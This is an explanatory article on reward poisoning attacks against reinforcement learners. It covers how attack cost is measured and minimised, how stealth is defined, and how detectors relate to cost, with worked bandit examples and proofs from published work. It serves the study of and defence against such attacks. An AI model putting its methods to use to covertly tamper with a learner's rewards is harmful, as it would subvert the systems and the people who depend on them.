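# Stealthy reward poisoning: how attack cost is measured and minimised, and what detection adds to it

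## What reward poisoning is and what it means for it to go unnoticed

Reward poisoning is an attack on machine learning systems that learn by trial and error. Such a system acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever has scored well. Anyone who can alter the rewards during training can steer the behaviour without touching the system's code. Computer scientists have studied the attack mainly through mathematics and small simulations, and much of their work has focused on the least an attacker has to change to succeed. Many of them also make the plausible assumption that nobody will notice an attack that changes little, but few have tested it.

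### The learner and its environment

This kind of learning is called reinforcement learning, and it usually models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, which are the situations a learner can be in; actions; a reward function $R(s,a)$, which gives a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$; and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state.

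On a news site that learns from clicks, the state is what the site knows about the reader who has just arrived, the action is the article it puts at the top of the page, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 for none. A policy matches articles to readers. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) uses a news site as an example. The attacker tampers with the rewards so that readers from one political camp always see articles that reinforce or change their opinions.

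Comparing policies requires a way to combine rewards over a long run. The average-reward convention takes the mean reward per step as the number of steps grows without limit, which suits tasks with no natural end, such as keeping a warehouse stocked. The discounted convention multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), which supplies much of the field's vocabulary, uses average reward. The extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), covers both conventions with a single score $\rho$, a policy's rewards weighted by how often it visits each state.

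A learner that does not know the MDP has to find a good policy while it acts, and it loses reward along the way. Regret measures the loss. If $\rho^*$ is the average reward of the best policy and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, the regret after $T$ steps is

$$\rho^* T - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t .$$

A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that its loss per step shrinks towards zero.

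The simplest case has only one state. The learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. Researchers call this a bandit problem and call the options arms, both after the slot machine. A news site faces a bandit problem if it tries to find which of ten articles draws the most clicks and ignores differences between readers.

### The attacker's position and aims

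Jun and colleagues describe an attacker, Alice, who sits between the world and a bandit algorithm, Bob. In each round Bob picks an arm and the world produces a reward. Alice sees both, subtracts any amount she chooses from the reward (often zero), and passes the result to Bob, who is unaware of her. This arrangement is plausible because large commercial systems tend to choose arms, collect rewards and update their policies in separate components, so the reward has to pass between components before the learner uses it.

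In one simulation, Jun and colleagues gave Bob two arms whose average rewards differed by only 0.1. Without an attack, he pulled the worse arm 6 times in 10,000 rounds. When Alice poisoned his rewards, he pulled it 9,994 times.

Alice does not know the average reward of any arm when she starts, which makes her a black-box attacker. White-box attackers know more in advance, though what they know varies from paper to paper. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, give the attacker the whole training set and the learner's algorithm. They let the attacker change the recorded rewards in any way, but not the recorded states or actions. They prove that if the learner has finitely many states and actions, the attacker can install any policy by changing rewards alone. Rakhsha and colleagues give the attacker the true rewards and transition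 probabilities but not the algorithm. They also let the attacker alter the transition probabilities, which is a different attack and harder to carry out.

In most of this work the attacker wants something specific, a target policy for the learner to follow. Against a learner that simply adopts the best policy it can find, the target policy has to come out on top once the rewards have changed. Rakhsha and colleagues require it to win by a margin $\epsilon$:

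$$\rho(\pi_\dagger, \widehat{M}) \;\ge\; \rho(\pi, \widehat{M}) + \epsilon \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \neq \pi_\dagger ,$$

where $\pi_\dagger$ is the target policy and $\widehat{M}$ the poisoned MDP. Without the margin another policy could tie for first place, and the learner might settle on that one. A learner that is still exploring may never settle on any policy, so for this case Rakhsha and colleagues count the steps at which its action departs from the target policy. The attack succeeds if the share of such steps tends to zero.

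Other attackers only want the learner to do badly. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on learned control of wireless networks, describes an attacker who waits until the learner is performing well and then reverses the sign of its reward or scales it down. The learner comes to treat useful actions as harmful, but the attacker has no particular policy in mind. Such attacks matter in practice, but they are harder to fit into a theory of least cost because there is no natural threshold for how badly the learner must do, whereas an attack with a target policy succeeds when the learner adopts that policy.

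Poisoning also differs from an attack on a finished policy because it changes the policy itself. Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference with the video game Pong. An attacker who changes a few pixels on the screen can make a trained player misread the ball's position and move down instead of up, but the player's policy does not change. If a learner is poisoned and trains only once, on a fixed data set, the policy the attacker planted remains after the attacker has gone.

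### Planning from a fixed model and learning while acting

The attacker's problem depends on whether the learner is a planner or an online learner. A planner computes the best policy from a complete description of the environment, or from a fixed set of records used to estimate one, and the attacker alters the rewards once, before planning starts. An online learner gathers its own experience, so the attacker has to decide at every step whether to change the reward that has just arrived.

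Ma and colleagues give an example of the planning case that is small enough to check by hand. It has two states, A and B. In each, the learner can stay for a reward of 1 or move to the other state for a reward of 0. The training set holds four records, one for each pair of state and action, and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying for ever is worth 10, while moving once and then staying is worth 9, so the best policy is to stay. The attacker wants the learner to always move. The table shows the rewards before and after the attack. It also shows the result of reward shaping, a legitimate technique that adjusts rewards to speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

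| Record | Original reward | After poisoning | After shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, move | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, move | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Poisoning swaps the two values, so moving is now worth 10 and staying 9, and the learner moves. Shaping subtracts 1 from every reward, so staying is still worth more and the learner stays, having reached that answer faster. Both change the reward in each of the four records by exactly 1, so someone who measured only the size of the changes could not tell poisoning from shaping.

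### Three meanings of "stealthy"

Authors who call an attack stealthy usually mean one of three things, and they do not always say which.

For some researchers, an attack goes unnoticed if it changes the rewards only slightly. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues had a learner work out from 400 records how to steer a simulated vehicle to a destination, and they poisoned the rewards so that it steered somewhere else. The combined change measured 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards on the same scale. The result is alarming because such a small change was enough to redirect the vehicle.

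Others mean that the changes are rare. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, study an attacker who changes the learner's choice of arm but not the reward, and they define the cost as the number of rounds in which the attacker interferes. Ma and colleagues point out that their own method can produce attacks that change only a small fraction of the records, and they call such attacks "harder to detect", though they don't name a detector. Rare changes are not necessarily small, since an attacker who changes only a few records will often have to make each change larger. On the news site, a click is 1 or 0, so the attacker can only flip a reward or leave it as it is. Jun and colleagues, who let Alice subtract any amount, concede that rewards with bounds or discrete values would need a new analysis.

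The remaining sense, and the strictest, comes from Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, in which the learner runs a statistical test on its data to detect attacks. The learner picks $\delta$, and when there is no attack, the test raises a false alarm with probability at most $\delta$ over the whole run. An attack is stealthy if, in every environment, the test detects it with probability at most $\delta$. This definition sets no explicit limit on the size of the changes, and an attack that is stealthy against one test may be easy to detect with another.

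Recent work still mixes these senses. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts by limiting the total size of the changes, which is stealth in the first sense. It then argues that spending this budget freely across the data set, instead of under strict local limits, lets the attack hide within the data distribution and get past common defences. This is stealth in the third sense, and whether the attack achieves it depends on the defences.

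Attack cost and detectability have to be assessed separately, because a low-cost attack can be detected and a high-cost one can escape a test. In the two-state example, the attacker changed every record by the full distance between the two possible rewards. But the data set holds only one record for each state and action, so a test that looks for disagreement among rewards for the same action would have nothing to compare. In the bandit example, Alice's total changes grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is a low attack cost. Wang and colleagues still detected her attack with high probability in simulation, by checking whether all the rewards from one arm could share a single distribution. A toy data set and a batch of simulations cannot show how often low cost and low detectability fail to coincide.

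### How cost came to stand in for detection

Rakhsha and colleagues state the usual assumption most clearly in their 2020 framework, where they write that the attacker wants a "stealthy attack with minimal cost to avoid being detected". The extended version repeats the phrase. For reward attacks, they minimise the distance between the old rewards and the new ones, subject to the condition that the target policy outperforms the others by the margin $\epsilon$. Avoiding detection is the reason for minimising cost, but the optimisation problem does not represent detection, since it contains no observer, test or probability of an alarm.

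This would do no harm if every plausible detector were more likely to raise an alarm as the attack's cost rose. The authors do not argue for that, and their own framework makes it awkward to assume, because it allows several measures of distance, and the lowest-cost attack under one can have a high cost under another. If low cost were the same as stealth, each measure would have its own stealthiest attack, and the only way to choose between them would be to ask who is watching and what they check. Wang and colleagues similarly complain that none of the earlier work they review on bandits and reinforcement learning, including the 2019 paper by Ma and colleagues, allows for a learner that tries to detect the attack.

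The history helps to explain the omission, because the mathematics began with incentives that nobody was trying to hide. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, consider a teacher who gives gold stars for correct homework, parents who allow more television to a child who comes straight home, and a firm that offers discounts. Each adds rewards to somebody else's decision problem to change what that person does. The added rewards cannot be negative, since punishments are forbidden, and their expected total is capped because the interested party has to pay for them. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, take up the case in which the interested party has one particular policy in mind, and solve it with a linear program when that party knows the agent's own rewards. That is very nearly the later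 attack problem, and the limit on spending was there from the start for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

In 2018, Jun and colleagues introduced a reward poisoning attack on two popular bandit algorithms that needs no advance knowledge of the arms. Ma and colleagues extended reward poisoning to full MDPs in 2019, attacking a learner that trains on a fixed batch of data, and in 2020 Rakhsha and colleagues added the average-reward setting and online learners. By then, researchers had a new reason for the existing limit on attack cost, which was to keep the attack concealed. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) still judges attacks by their cost. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an attacker to install a target policy within a limited budget in a class of environments called linear MDPs, and separates environments that are open to attack from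 those that resist it unless the attack cost is high.

To judge how exposed a learner is, an assessor first chooses a measure of cost and computes the least cost of a successful attack. This is a single sum for an attack on a planner and a running total for an attack on a learner that is still acting. The assessor next looks for anything in the environment, the learner or the attacker's lack of knowledge that raises this cost or rules the attack out, and then adds a detector to see which low-cost attacks get past it. The same steps apply to systems that learn from human preferences, but the unit of cost is different because the attacker reverses labels that mark which of two answers is better. Defence comes last because a defender needs to know what an attack costs and which attacks a test would miss before deciding how much protection to add.

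## Choosing a measure of attack cost

An assessor has to decide how to add up the attacker's changes before computing the minimum cost of an attack, and this decision can reverse the ranking of two attacks. A two-armed bandit illustrates this. The arms have mean rewards of 0.8 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attacker wants the learner to prefer the worse arm by a margin of 0.1.

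The better arm's average reward starts 0.3 ahead and must end 0.1 behind, so the gap must move by 0.4. If the attacker lowers the better arm's average by $x$ and raises the worse arm's by $y$, the attack succeeds whenever $x + y \ge 0.4$. Suppose first that the learner is a planner that reads the two averages once. The attacker then changes at most two numbers and only has to choose how to split 0.4 between them.

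### Norms of the change in the reward table

Papers on planners usually measure cost with a norm, which reduces a list of changes to one number. If $R$ is the original reward table and $\widehat{R}$ the poisoned one, the $\ell_p$ norm of the change is

$$\|\widehat{R} - R\|_p = \Big( \sum_{s,a} \big| \widehat{R}(s,a) - R(s,a) \big|^p \Big)^{1/p} .$$

The $\ell_p$ norm of the reward changes is the sum of their sizes when $p = 1$ and the square root of the sum of their squares when $p = 2$. As $p$ grows, the largest change accounts for more of the result, and the limit, written $\ell_\infty$, is the size of that change.

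| Attack on the two averages | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | Entries changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the better arm by 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Lower it by 0.3, raise the worse arm by 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.316 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Move both arms by 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.283 | 0.2 | 2 |

The least $\ell_1$ cost is 0.4, and every split of the change between the two arms achieves it. Squaring gives large changes disproportionate weight, so the $\ell_2$ cost is lowest, at 0.283, when both arms move by 0.2. This even split also has the least $\ell_\infty$ cost, 0.2, because if one arm moves by less than that, the other has to move by more. Lowering only the better arm has a cost of 0.4 in all three norms, which is the minimum under $\ell_1$ and twice the minimum under $\ell_\infty$. However, it has a lower cost than the even split if the assessor counts changed entries.

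The $\ell_\infty$ norm suits an observer who has a trusted value for each entry and raises an alarm if any entry differs from its trusted value by more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.3, a change of 0.4 to one arm raises an alarm but the even split does not. The norm is misleading for large tables because it is the same whether the attacker changed one entry or a thousand entries by 0.2.

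The $\ell_2$ norm suits an observer whose trusted values are noisy estimates, because a standard statistical test of the whole table would add up squared deviations. It can still be small when one change is conspicuous. In one simulation, Ma and colleagues made a learner take a different route through a grid of cells. The $\ell_2$ cost, which they call small, was 2.64, compared with a norm of 21.61 for the original rewards. But one reward at the goal rose from 0 to 2.139, which is more than the reward of 2 for getting there, and this change accounts for about two thirds of the sum of squares.

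It is harder to name a natural observer for $\ell_1$. It might be someone who reviews the overall amount of tampering, but a person who checks totals would see only the net change, in which changes in opposite directions cancel. In the two-arm example, both attacks have an $\ell_1$ cost of 0.4, but the even split leaves the sum of the averages at 1.3, while attacking the better arm alone lowers it to 0.9.

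The choice of norm matters less if the attacker must leave the rewards of the target policy's own actions unchanged. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the attacker must then lower the reward of every other action by at least some minimum amount, and that lowering each by exactly its minimum is optimal in any norm. In the two-arm example, the attacker must lower the better arm's reward by 0.4. The result depends on this restriction, without which the attacker could halve the $\ell_\infty$ cost by changing both arms' rewards.

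### From tables to records and steps

A learner that trains on recorded data computes average rewards from individual records, so Ma and colleagues take the norm over records. The cost then depends on the size of the data set. With $n$ records for each arm, the least $\ell_1$ cost in the two-arm example is $0.4n$, the least $\ell_2$ cost is $0.283\sqrt{n}$ and the least $\ell_\infty$ cost is still 0.2. Ma and colleagues prove upper bounds that scale with $n$ in the same way for any finite MDP. An $\ell_1$ cost that doubles when the data set doubles does not mean that the learner has become harder to attack. Costs measured in different norms also cannot be compared. Ma and colleagues report a cost of 0.73 for their simulated vehicle, which is an $\ell_2$ norm over 400 records. The $\ell_1$ norm of the same changes could be as high as 14.6.

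A difference in the number of records also breaks the tie between the arms. Suppose the data set has 10 records of the better arm and 1,000 of the worse one. Lowering each of the 10 by 0.4 has an $\ell_1$ cost of 4, while moving every record by 0.2 has a cost of 202. If the numbers were reversed, raising the 10 records of the worse arm would have the lowest $\ell_1$ cost. Under $\ell_1$, the best attack therefore changes the arm with fewer records, regardless of which arm is better. Moving every record by 0.2 still has the lower $\ell_\infty$ cost.

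Minimising the $\ell_1$ norm also doesn't determine how the change is spread within a single arm. The learner only uses the average of the 10 records, so the attacker could leave nine of them alone and lower the tenth by 4, again at an $\ell_1$ cost of 4. Minimising this norm can produce attacks that change few records, which Ma and colleagues call harder to detect. But this one would be very easy to detect, because the changed record would be about −3.2, forty standard deviations below the arm's true average. Ma and colleagues prove that spreading the change evenly never raises the cost in any of these norms, so at least one optimal attack always shifts all records of the same state and action by the same amount.

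When the learner is still acting, the attacker pays at every step, and the usual measure is the summed change over time. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues write it for a learner that goes through $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{h=1}^{H} | \delta_{t,h} | ,$$

where $\delta_{t,h}$ is the amount by which the attacker changes the reward at step $h$ of episode $t$. Other authors count the steps at which the attacker changes anything at all. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this count, which they also write as $C$, so the same letter stands for an amount in one paper and a number of steps in another.

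In the two-arm example, suppose the learner plays 10,000 rounds and the attacker shifts an arm's reward whenever the learner pulls that arm. Each attack below leaves the learner with the same gap of 0.1, so suppose also that the learner pulls the better arm 100 times in each case while exploring.

| Attack at each pull | Largest change | Summed change | Rounds altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the better arm by 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 | 100 |
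| Move both arms by 0.2 | 0.2 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Raise the worse arm by 0.4 | 0.4 | 3,960 | 9,900 |

Which attack has the lowest cost depends on how cost is measured. The even split had the lowest cost against the planner under both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$. Over 10,000 rounds, however, it costs fifty times as much as lowering the better arm, because the attacker keeps incurring costs after the learner has done what the attacker wanted. The same reversal appears in simulations by Rakhsha and colleagues with a chain of four states and a navigation task with nine. Against a planner, with cost measured by the largest change, an unrestricted attack cost much less than one that had to leave the target policy's actions alone. Against a learner that was still acting, the unrestricted attack's cost grew in proportion to time, while the restricted attack's cost was low.

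Different measures of cost over time also correspond to different ways of getting caught. The number of altered rounds matters if somebody checks a random sample against the true rewards. A check of 50 rounds would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 100 altered rounds in the first row of the table, and would be certain to include one in the second. But the count is the same whether the attacker changes a reward by 0.001 or by 4. The summed change often reflects the attacker's expense more closely than the chance of detection. Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of a seller who promotes a product with fake purchases and reviews, each of which takes effort or money whether or not the platform is watching.

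Averages over time need particular care. The framework in Rakhsha and colleagues defines the average cost of a reward attack, leaving aside a weight discussed below, as

$$\frac{1}{T} \Big( \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big| \widehat{R}_t(s_t,a_t) - R(s_t,a_t) \big|^p \Big)^{1/p} .$$

Under this formula, an attacker who changes every reward by 0.2 has an average cost of 0.2 if $p = 1$. If $p = 2$, the average cost is 0.002 after 10,000 steps and tends to zero even though the changes never shrink, because the norm of the changes grows with $\sqrt{T}$ but is divided by $T$. A claim that average cost vanishes is therefore informative for $p = 1$, which Rakhsha and colleagues recommend for this setting and use in their simulations, but much less so for larger values.

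Even when attack cost is a plain sum, its growth rate doesn't determine its size. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues count an environment as open to attack if the total cost grows sublinearly in the number of episodes, $T$. A total of $1{,}000\sqrt{T}$ would qualify, yet after 10,000 episodes it would average 10 per episode. The section on online attacks covers how quickly totals grow against a learner that explores.

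### Caps on a single change

Some authors do not minimise the size of the changes at all, and only cap it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, let the attacker add any $\delta_t$ to the reward at step $t$ as long as

$$|\delta_t| \le \Delta \quad \text{for every } t .$$

A cap reasonably models a filter that rejects implausible rewards. In the two-arm example, a constant shift succeeds against the planner if the cap is at least 0.2 and fails if it is lower. But a cap alone lets an attacker change every reward by the full $\Delta$ for as long as training lasts, and an observer who tracks averages would have thousands of chances to notice.

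Zhang and colleagues define "attack cost" as the expected number of rounds in which the learner's estimates do not yet favour the target policy, so it measures how long the attacker has to wait. An attacker who tampers more, within the cap, may well finish sooner and so have a lower attack cost, whereas in most other papers more tampering means a higher one. Anyone comparing results across papers should first check how each paper defines the term.

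Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, limit both the change to each data point and the total change. Xu, Zeng and Singh, in a 2022 paper on online reinforcement learning, argue that a stealthy attack should change little at each step, in each episode and over all of training. They leave the per-episode limit out of their theory to keep it tractable, and apply it only in their experiments. The period over which changes are counted matters because ten changes of 0.4 in one episode may look odd, while ten spread over a year would not. Xu and colleagues also had to adapt their attack before they could compare it with an earlier one, which minimised the change per training batch.

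### Weighing reward changes against transition changes

An attacker who can alter the environment as well as the rewards needs a way to compare a change in a reward with a change in a probability. In their first paper, Rakhsha and colleagues avoid the problem by studying the two kinds of attack separately, and note that a joint attack would require them to combine the costs. The extended version does this with two weights, $C_r$ for rewards and $C_p$ for transitions:

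$$\Big( \sum_{s,a} \Big( C_r \, \big| \widehat{R}(s,a) - R(s,a) \big| + C_p \sum_{s'} \big| \widehat{P}(s,a,s') - P(s,a,s') \big| \Big)^p \Big)^{1/p} ,$$

where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. If $C_p$ is very large, the attacker will only change rewards. If $C_r$ is very large, the attacker will only change transitions, where that can succeed at all.

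The weights reflect a judgement about which kind of tampering is harder to do or easier to notice, and they determine which attack has the lowest cost. Rakhsha and colleagues bound the least cost by constructing an attack that makes an unwanted action less attractive by moving probability from a high-value next state to the lowest-value one. The value of a state is the reward the learner can expect after reaching it. Moving probability is worthwhile only if the difference in value exceeds $2C_p / (\gamma C_r)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Their simulations use $C_r = 3$, $C_p = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, which puts the threshold at about 0.67. With equal weights it would be about 2.02, and the attacker would more often change the reward instead.

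Their simulations found that a joint attack can cost much less than an attack on rewards alone. It can never cost more, because the attacker can leave the transitions untouched. How much less it costs depends partly on the choice to weight reward changes three times as heavily per unit. The comparison also depends on the units of reward. Rescaling all the rewards from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of 0 to 10 doesn't change the learner's best policy, but it makes the reward part of the cost ten times larger and leaves the transition part the same. Unless the weights are rescaled too, the comparison changes for no good reason. An assessor who cannot defend the ratio of the weights would do better to report how the result varies with it.

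### Minimising cost, spending a budget or trading the two

The measure of cost must also be usable in an optimisation problem that can be solved. One option, as in the framework of Rakhsha and colleagues, is to fix what counts as success and minimise the cost of reaching it. This suits an attack on a planner, where the target policy either beats the other policies by the required margin or does not, and Ma and colleagues use it there too. It also gives an assessor a single figure to compare with what a defender could notice.

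An alternative is to fix a budget and ask how much the attacker can achieve with it. For the planner with two arms, the two framings give the same information. If no average may change by more than $B$, the largest margin the attacker can reach is $2B - 0.3$. A budget of 0.2 therefore allows a margin of exactly 0.1, matching the earlier cost of 0.2 for that margin, and a budget of 0.15 allows only a tie. If the budget limits the $\ell_1$ cost instead, the largest margin is $B - 0.3$, and a budget of 0.2 is not enough for the worse arm to catch up.

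Budgets are more useful when an attack can succeed to varying degrees. Xu, Zeng and Singh use them for an attacker who wants the learner to perform as badly as possible, whatever policy it learns. They define the optimal attack for a fixed budget because a larger budget allows more damage, so no attack is likely to have both the smallest budget and the greatest damage.

Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same reasoning to an attacker with a target policy, and describe an attack by three numbers:

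$$D = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} d\big(a_t, \pi_\dagger(s_t)\big)\Big], \qquad C = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} |\Delta_t|\Big], \qquad B = \max_t |\Delta_t| .$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the change to the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. The distance $d$ between two actions ranges from 0 to 1. For discrete actions, such as bandit arms, it is 0 if the learner takes the target action and 1 otherwise. For continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies, it is the straight-line distance divided by the largest possible distance. Xu and Singh write $\epsilon$ instead of $D$, but their $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the margin. They call an attack efficient when all three numbers are low.

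Reporting three numbers avoids an arbitrary weighting, but it often leaves two attacks unranked. In the example with 10,000 rounds, lowering the better arm's rewards gives $D = 0.01$, $C = 40$ and $B = 0.4$. The even split gives $D = 0.01$, $C = 2{,}000$ and $B = 0.2$. An observer with a tight tolerance for single rewards is more likely to catch the attack on the better arm, and one who adds up the changes is more likely to catch the even split.

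*Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the published version of Xu and Singh's paper (2025), presents an attack that needs a "minimal per-step perturbation". The claim holds within their framework. In the 2023 version, Xu and Singh guarantee efficiency for attacks whose changes shrink to zero as the learner's action approaches the target action. This condition excludes the even split, which also changes the target arm's reward.

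The remaining framing puts cost and success into one objective. In their 2021 paper, Rakhsha and colleagues consider $L$ learners that face the same environment one after another, each for $T$ steps, and the attacker minimises

$$\frac{1}{LT} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \big| r_t^{(l)} - r_t'^{(l)} \big| + \lambda\, \mathbb{1}\big[a_t^{(l)} \ne \pi_\dagger(s_t^{(l)})\big] \Big) ,$$

where $r_t^{(l)}$ is the true reward of learner $l$, $r_t'^{(l)}$ is the reward it receives, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when its action departs from the target policy and 0 otherwise. The attacker pays for each change to a reward and pays a further $\lambda$ for each step off the target policy. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* uses a related compromise for an attacker with no target policy. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward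 Poisoning Attacks* (2025) the attacker gets to replace the reward at each step with a fixed probability, and minimises the learner's expected return under a soft limit on the budget.

A single objective always produces a ranking, but the ranking depends on $\lambda$. In the two-arm example, suppose that without an attack a learner would pull the worse arm 100 times in 10,000 rounds. Doing nothing then costs the attacker $0.99\lambda$ per round, and lowering the better arm's rewards costs $0.004 + 0.01\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below about 0.004, the attacker's best choice is not to attack. This threshold falls over a longer run, because a no-regret learner under attack pulls the better arm in a shrinking share of rounds, which reduces the attack's cost per round.

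Averaging attack cost over many learners can also hide heavy tampering with a few of them. The attacker in the 2021 paper starts with no knowledge of the environment and learns about it by replacing the first few learners' rewards with coin flips. If enough learners follow, those early changes add almost nothing to the average, but anyone who examined one of the first learners would find that none of its rewards came from the environment.

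## Computing the least cost against a learner that plans from a fixed model

Against a planner, the attacker makes every change before planning starts, so the least cost of a successful attack is the solution of a single optimisation problem. Rakhsha and colleagues look for the poisoned reward table $\widehat{R}$ that is closest to the true table $R$ and still makes the target policy best by the margin:

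$$\min_{\widehat{R}} \; \|\widehat{R} - R\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi_\dagger, \widehat{M}) \ge \rho(\pi, \widehat{M}) + \epsilon \;\text{ for every } \pi \ne \pi_\dagger .$$

The attacker does not need to know the planning algorithm, because any correct planner will return the best policy. An attacker who knows less about the environment cannot achieve a lower cost than this minimum, so it is a cautious starting figure for an assessor.

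### Checking one deviation at a time

In this form the problem has one constraint for every policy other than the target. A policy picks one of $|A|$ actions in each of $|S|$ states, so there are $|A|^{|S|} - 1$ constraints. With two actions, there are 15 constraints for four states and about $10^{30}$ for 100 states, which is far too many to write down.

Nearly all of these constraints are redundant. Rakhsha and colleagues call a policy a neighbour of the target policy if the two differ in exactly one state, and write $\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}$ for the neighbour that takes action $a$ in state $s$. They prove that if the target policy beats each neighbour by $\epsilon$, it beats every other policy by $\epsilon$. There are only $|S|(|A|-1)$ neighbours, which is 4 in the four-state case and 100 in the larger one.

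It is not obvious that this should work. Two deviations might each lose reward alone and gain it together, like a detour that pays off only if the learner takes both turns. The proof rules this out with a standard identity about action values. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the reward that a learner can expect, relative to the average for policy $\pi$, if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ once and follows $\pi$ from then on. Let $\mu^\pi(s)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. Then for any two policies

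$$\rho^{\pi} - \rho^{\pi'} = \sum_s \mu^{\pi'}(s) \big( Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s)) - Q^{\pi}(s,\pi'(s)) \big) .$$

If $\pi$ is the target policy and $\pi'$ a neighbour, only one term of the sum is nonzero. So if the target policy outperforms every neighbour, the target action has the highest value in every state, and by the same identity no policy that deviates in several states can do better.

That shows the target policy is best, but not yet that it is best by $\epsilon$. If a policy differs from the target policy in several states, switching to the target action in at least one of them must raise its score, because the target policy scores higher. Repeating such switches until only one difference remains produces a neighbour, which scores at least $\epsilon$ below the target policy. The score never falls along the way, so the original policy must also score at least $\epsilon$ below the target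 policy.

The argument holds only if every policy visits every state from time to time, which Rakhsha and colleagues assume throughout. Otherwise, a deviation in a state that the target policy never reaches would not change the score, so comparing the target policy with its neighbours could not show whether the deviation was harmful.

The reduced problem is also easy to solve. A policy's score is the sum of its rewards weighted by visit shares, which depend only on the transition probabilities. An attack on rewards doesn't change those probabilities, so the attacker can compute the shares in advance and treat them as constants. Every constraint is then linear in the rewards, and every $\ell_p$ norm with $p \ge 1$ is a convex function of them. The problem is therefore convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and standard software can find it.

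### The shortfall of the target policy

The cost depends mainly on how far the target policy falls short of each neighbour. Rakhsha and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call $\chi$ (chi):

$$\chi_\epsilon(s,a) = \max\left\{ 0, \; \frac{\rho^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}} - \rho^{\pi_\dagger} + \epsilon}{\mu^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)} \right\} \quad \text{for } a \ne \pi_\dagger(s),$$

with $\chi_\epsilon = 0$ for the target policy's own actions. All the quantities refer to the environment before the attack. The numerator is the neighbour's lead over the target policy plus the margin, which is how far the neighbour's score has to fall. Lowering the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ by 1 lowers that score only by the share of time the neighbour spends in $s$, so the required change is the numerator divided by that share.

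This suggests lowering every non-target reward by its own $\chi$. If $a$ is not the target action in state $s$, the target policy never takes it there, so lowering its reward leaves the target policy's score unchanged. Only one neighbour takes $a$ in $s$, so each remaining constraint has its own reward, which can be lowered without affecting the other constraints. Since $\chi$ is finite for any target policy, a successful attack on rewards always exists, and the least cost is at most the norm of $\chi$.

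The attacker can often do better by also raising the rewards of the target policy's actions, but only up to a point. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\alpha}{2} \, \|\chi_\epsilon\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\widehat{R} - R\|_p \;\le\; \|\chi_\epsilon\|_p$$

for the cheapest attack. The coefficient $\alpha$ measures how much the next state depends on what the learner does. For any two pairs of state and action, compare the probabilities with which they lead to each next state, take the smaller of the two each time and add up the results. The lowest total over all such comparisons is $\alpha$. It is 1 if every action in every state leads to the same distribution of next states, and 0 if some two pairs have no possible next state in common.

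The lower bound follows from how far an attack can move the gap between the target action and an alternative if it changes no reward by more than $x$. Raising the target action's reward by $x$ and lowering the alternative's by $x$ moves the gap by $2x$. The attack also changes the rewards the learner expects afterwards, but this affects the gap only to the extent that the two actions lead to different states, so the next step adds at most $2x(1-\alpha)$. The step after that adds at most $2x(1-\alpha)^2$, and so on, for a total of at most $2x/\alpha$. The gap has to move by $\chi$, so $x$ must be at least $\alpha\chi/2$.

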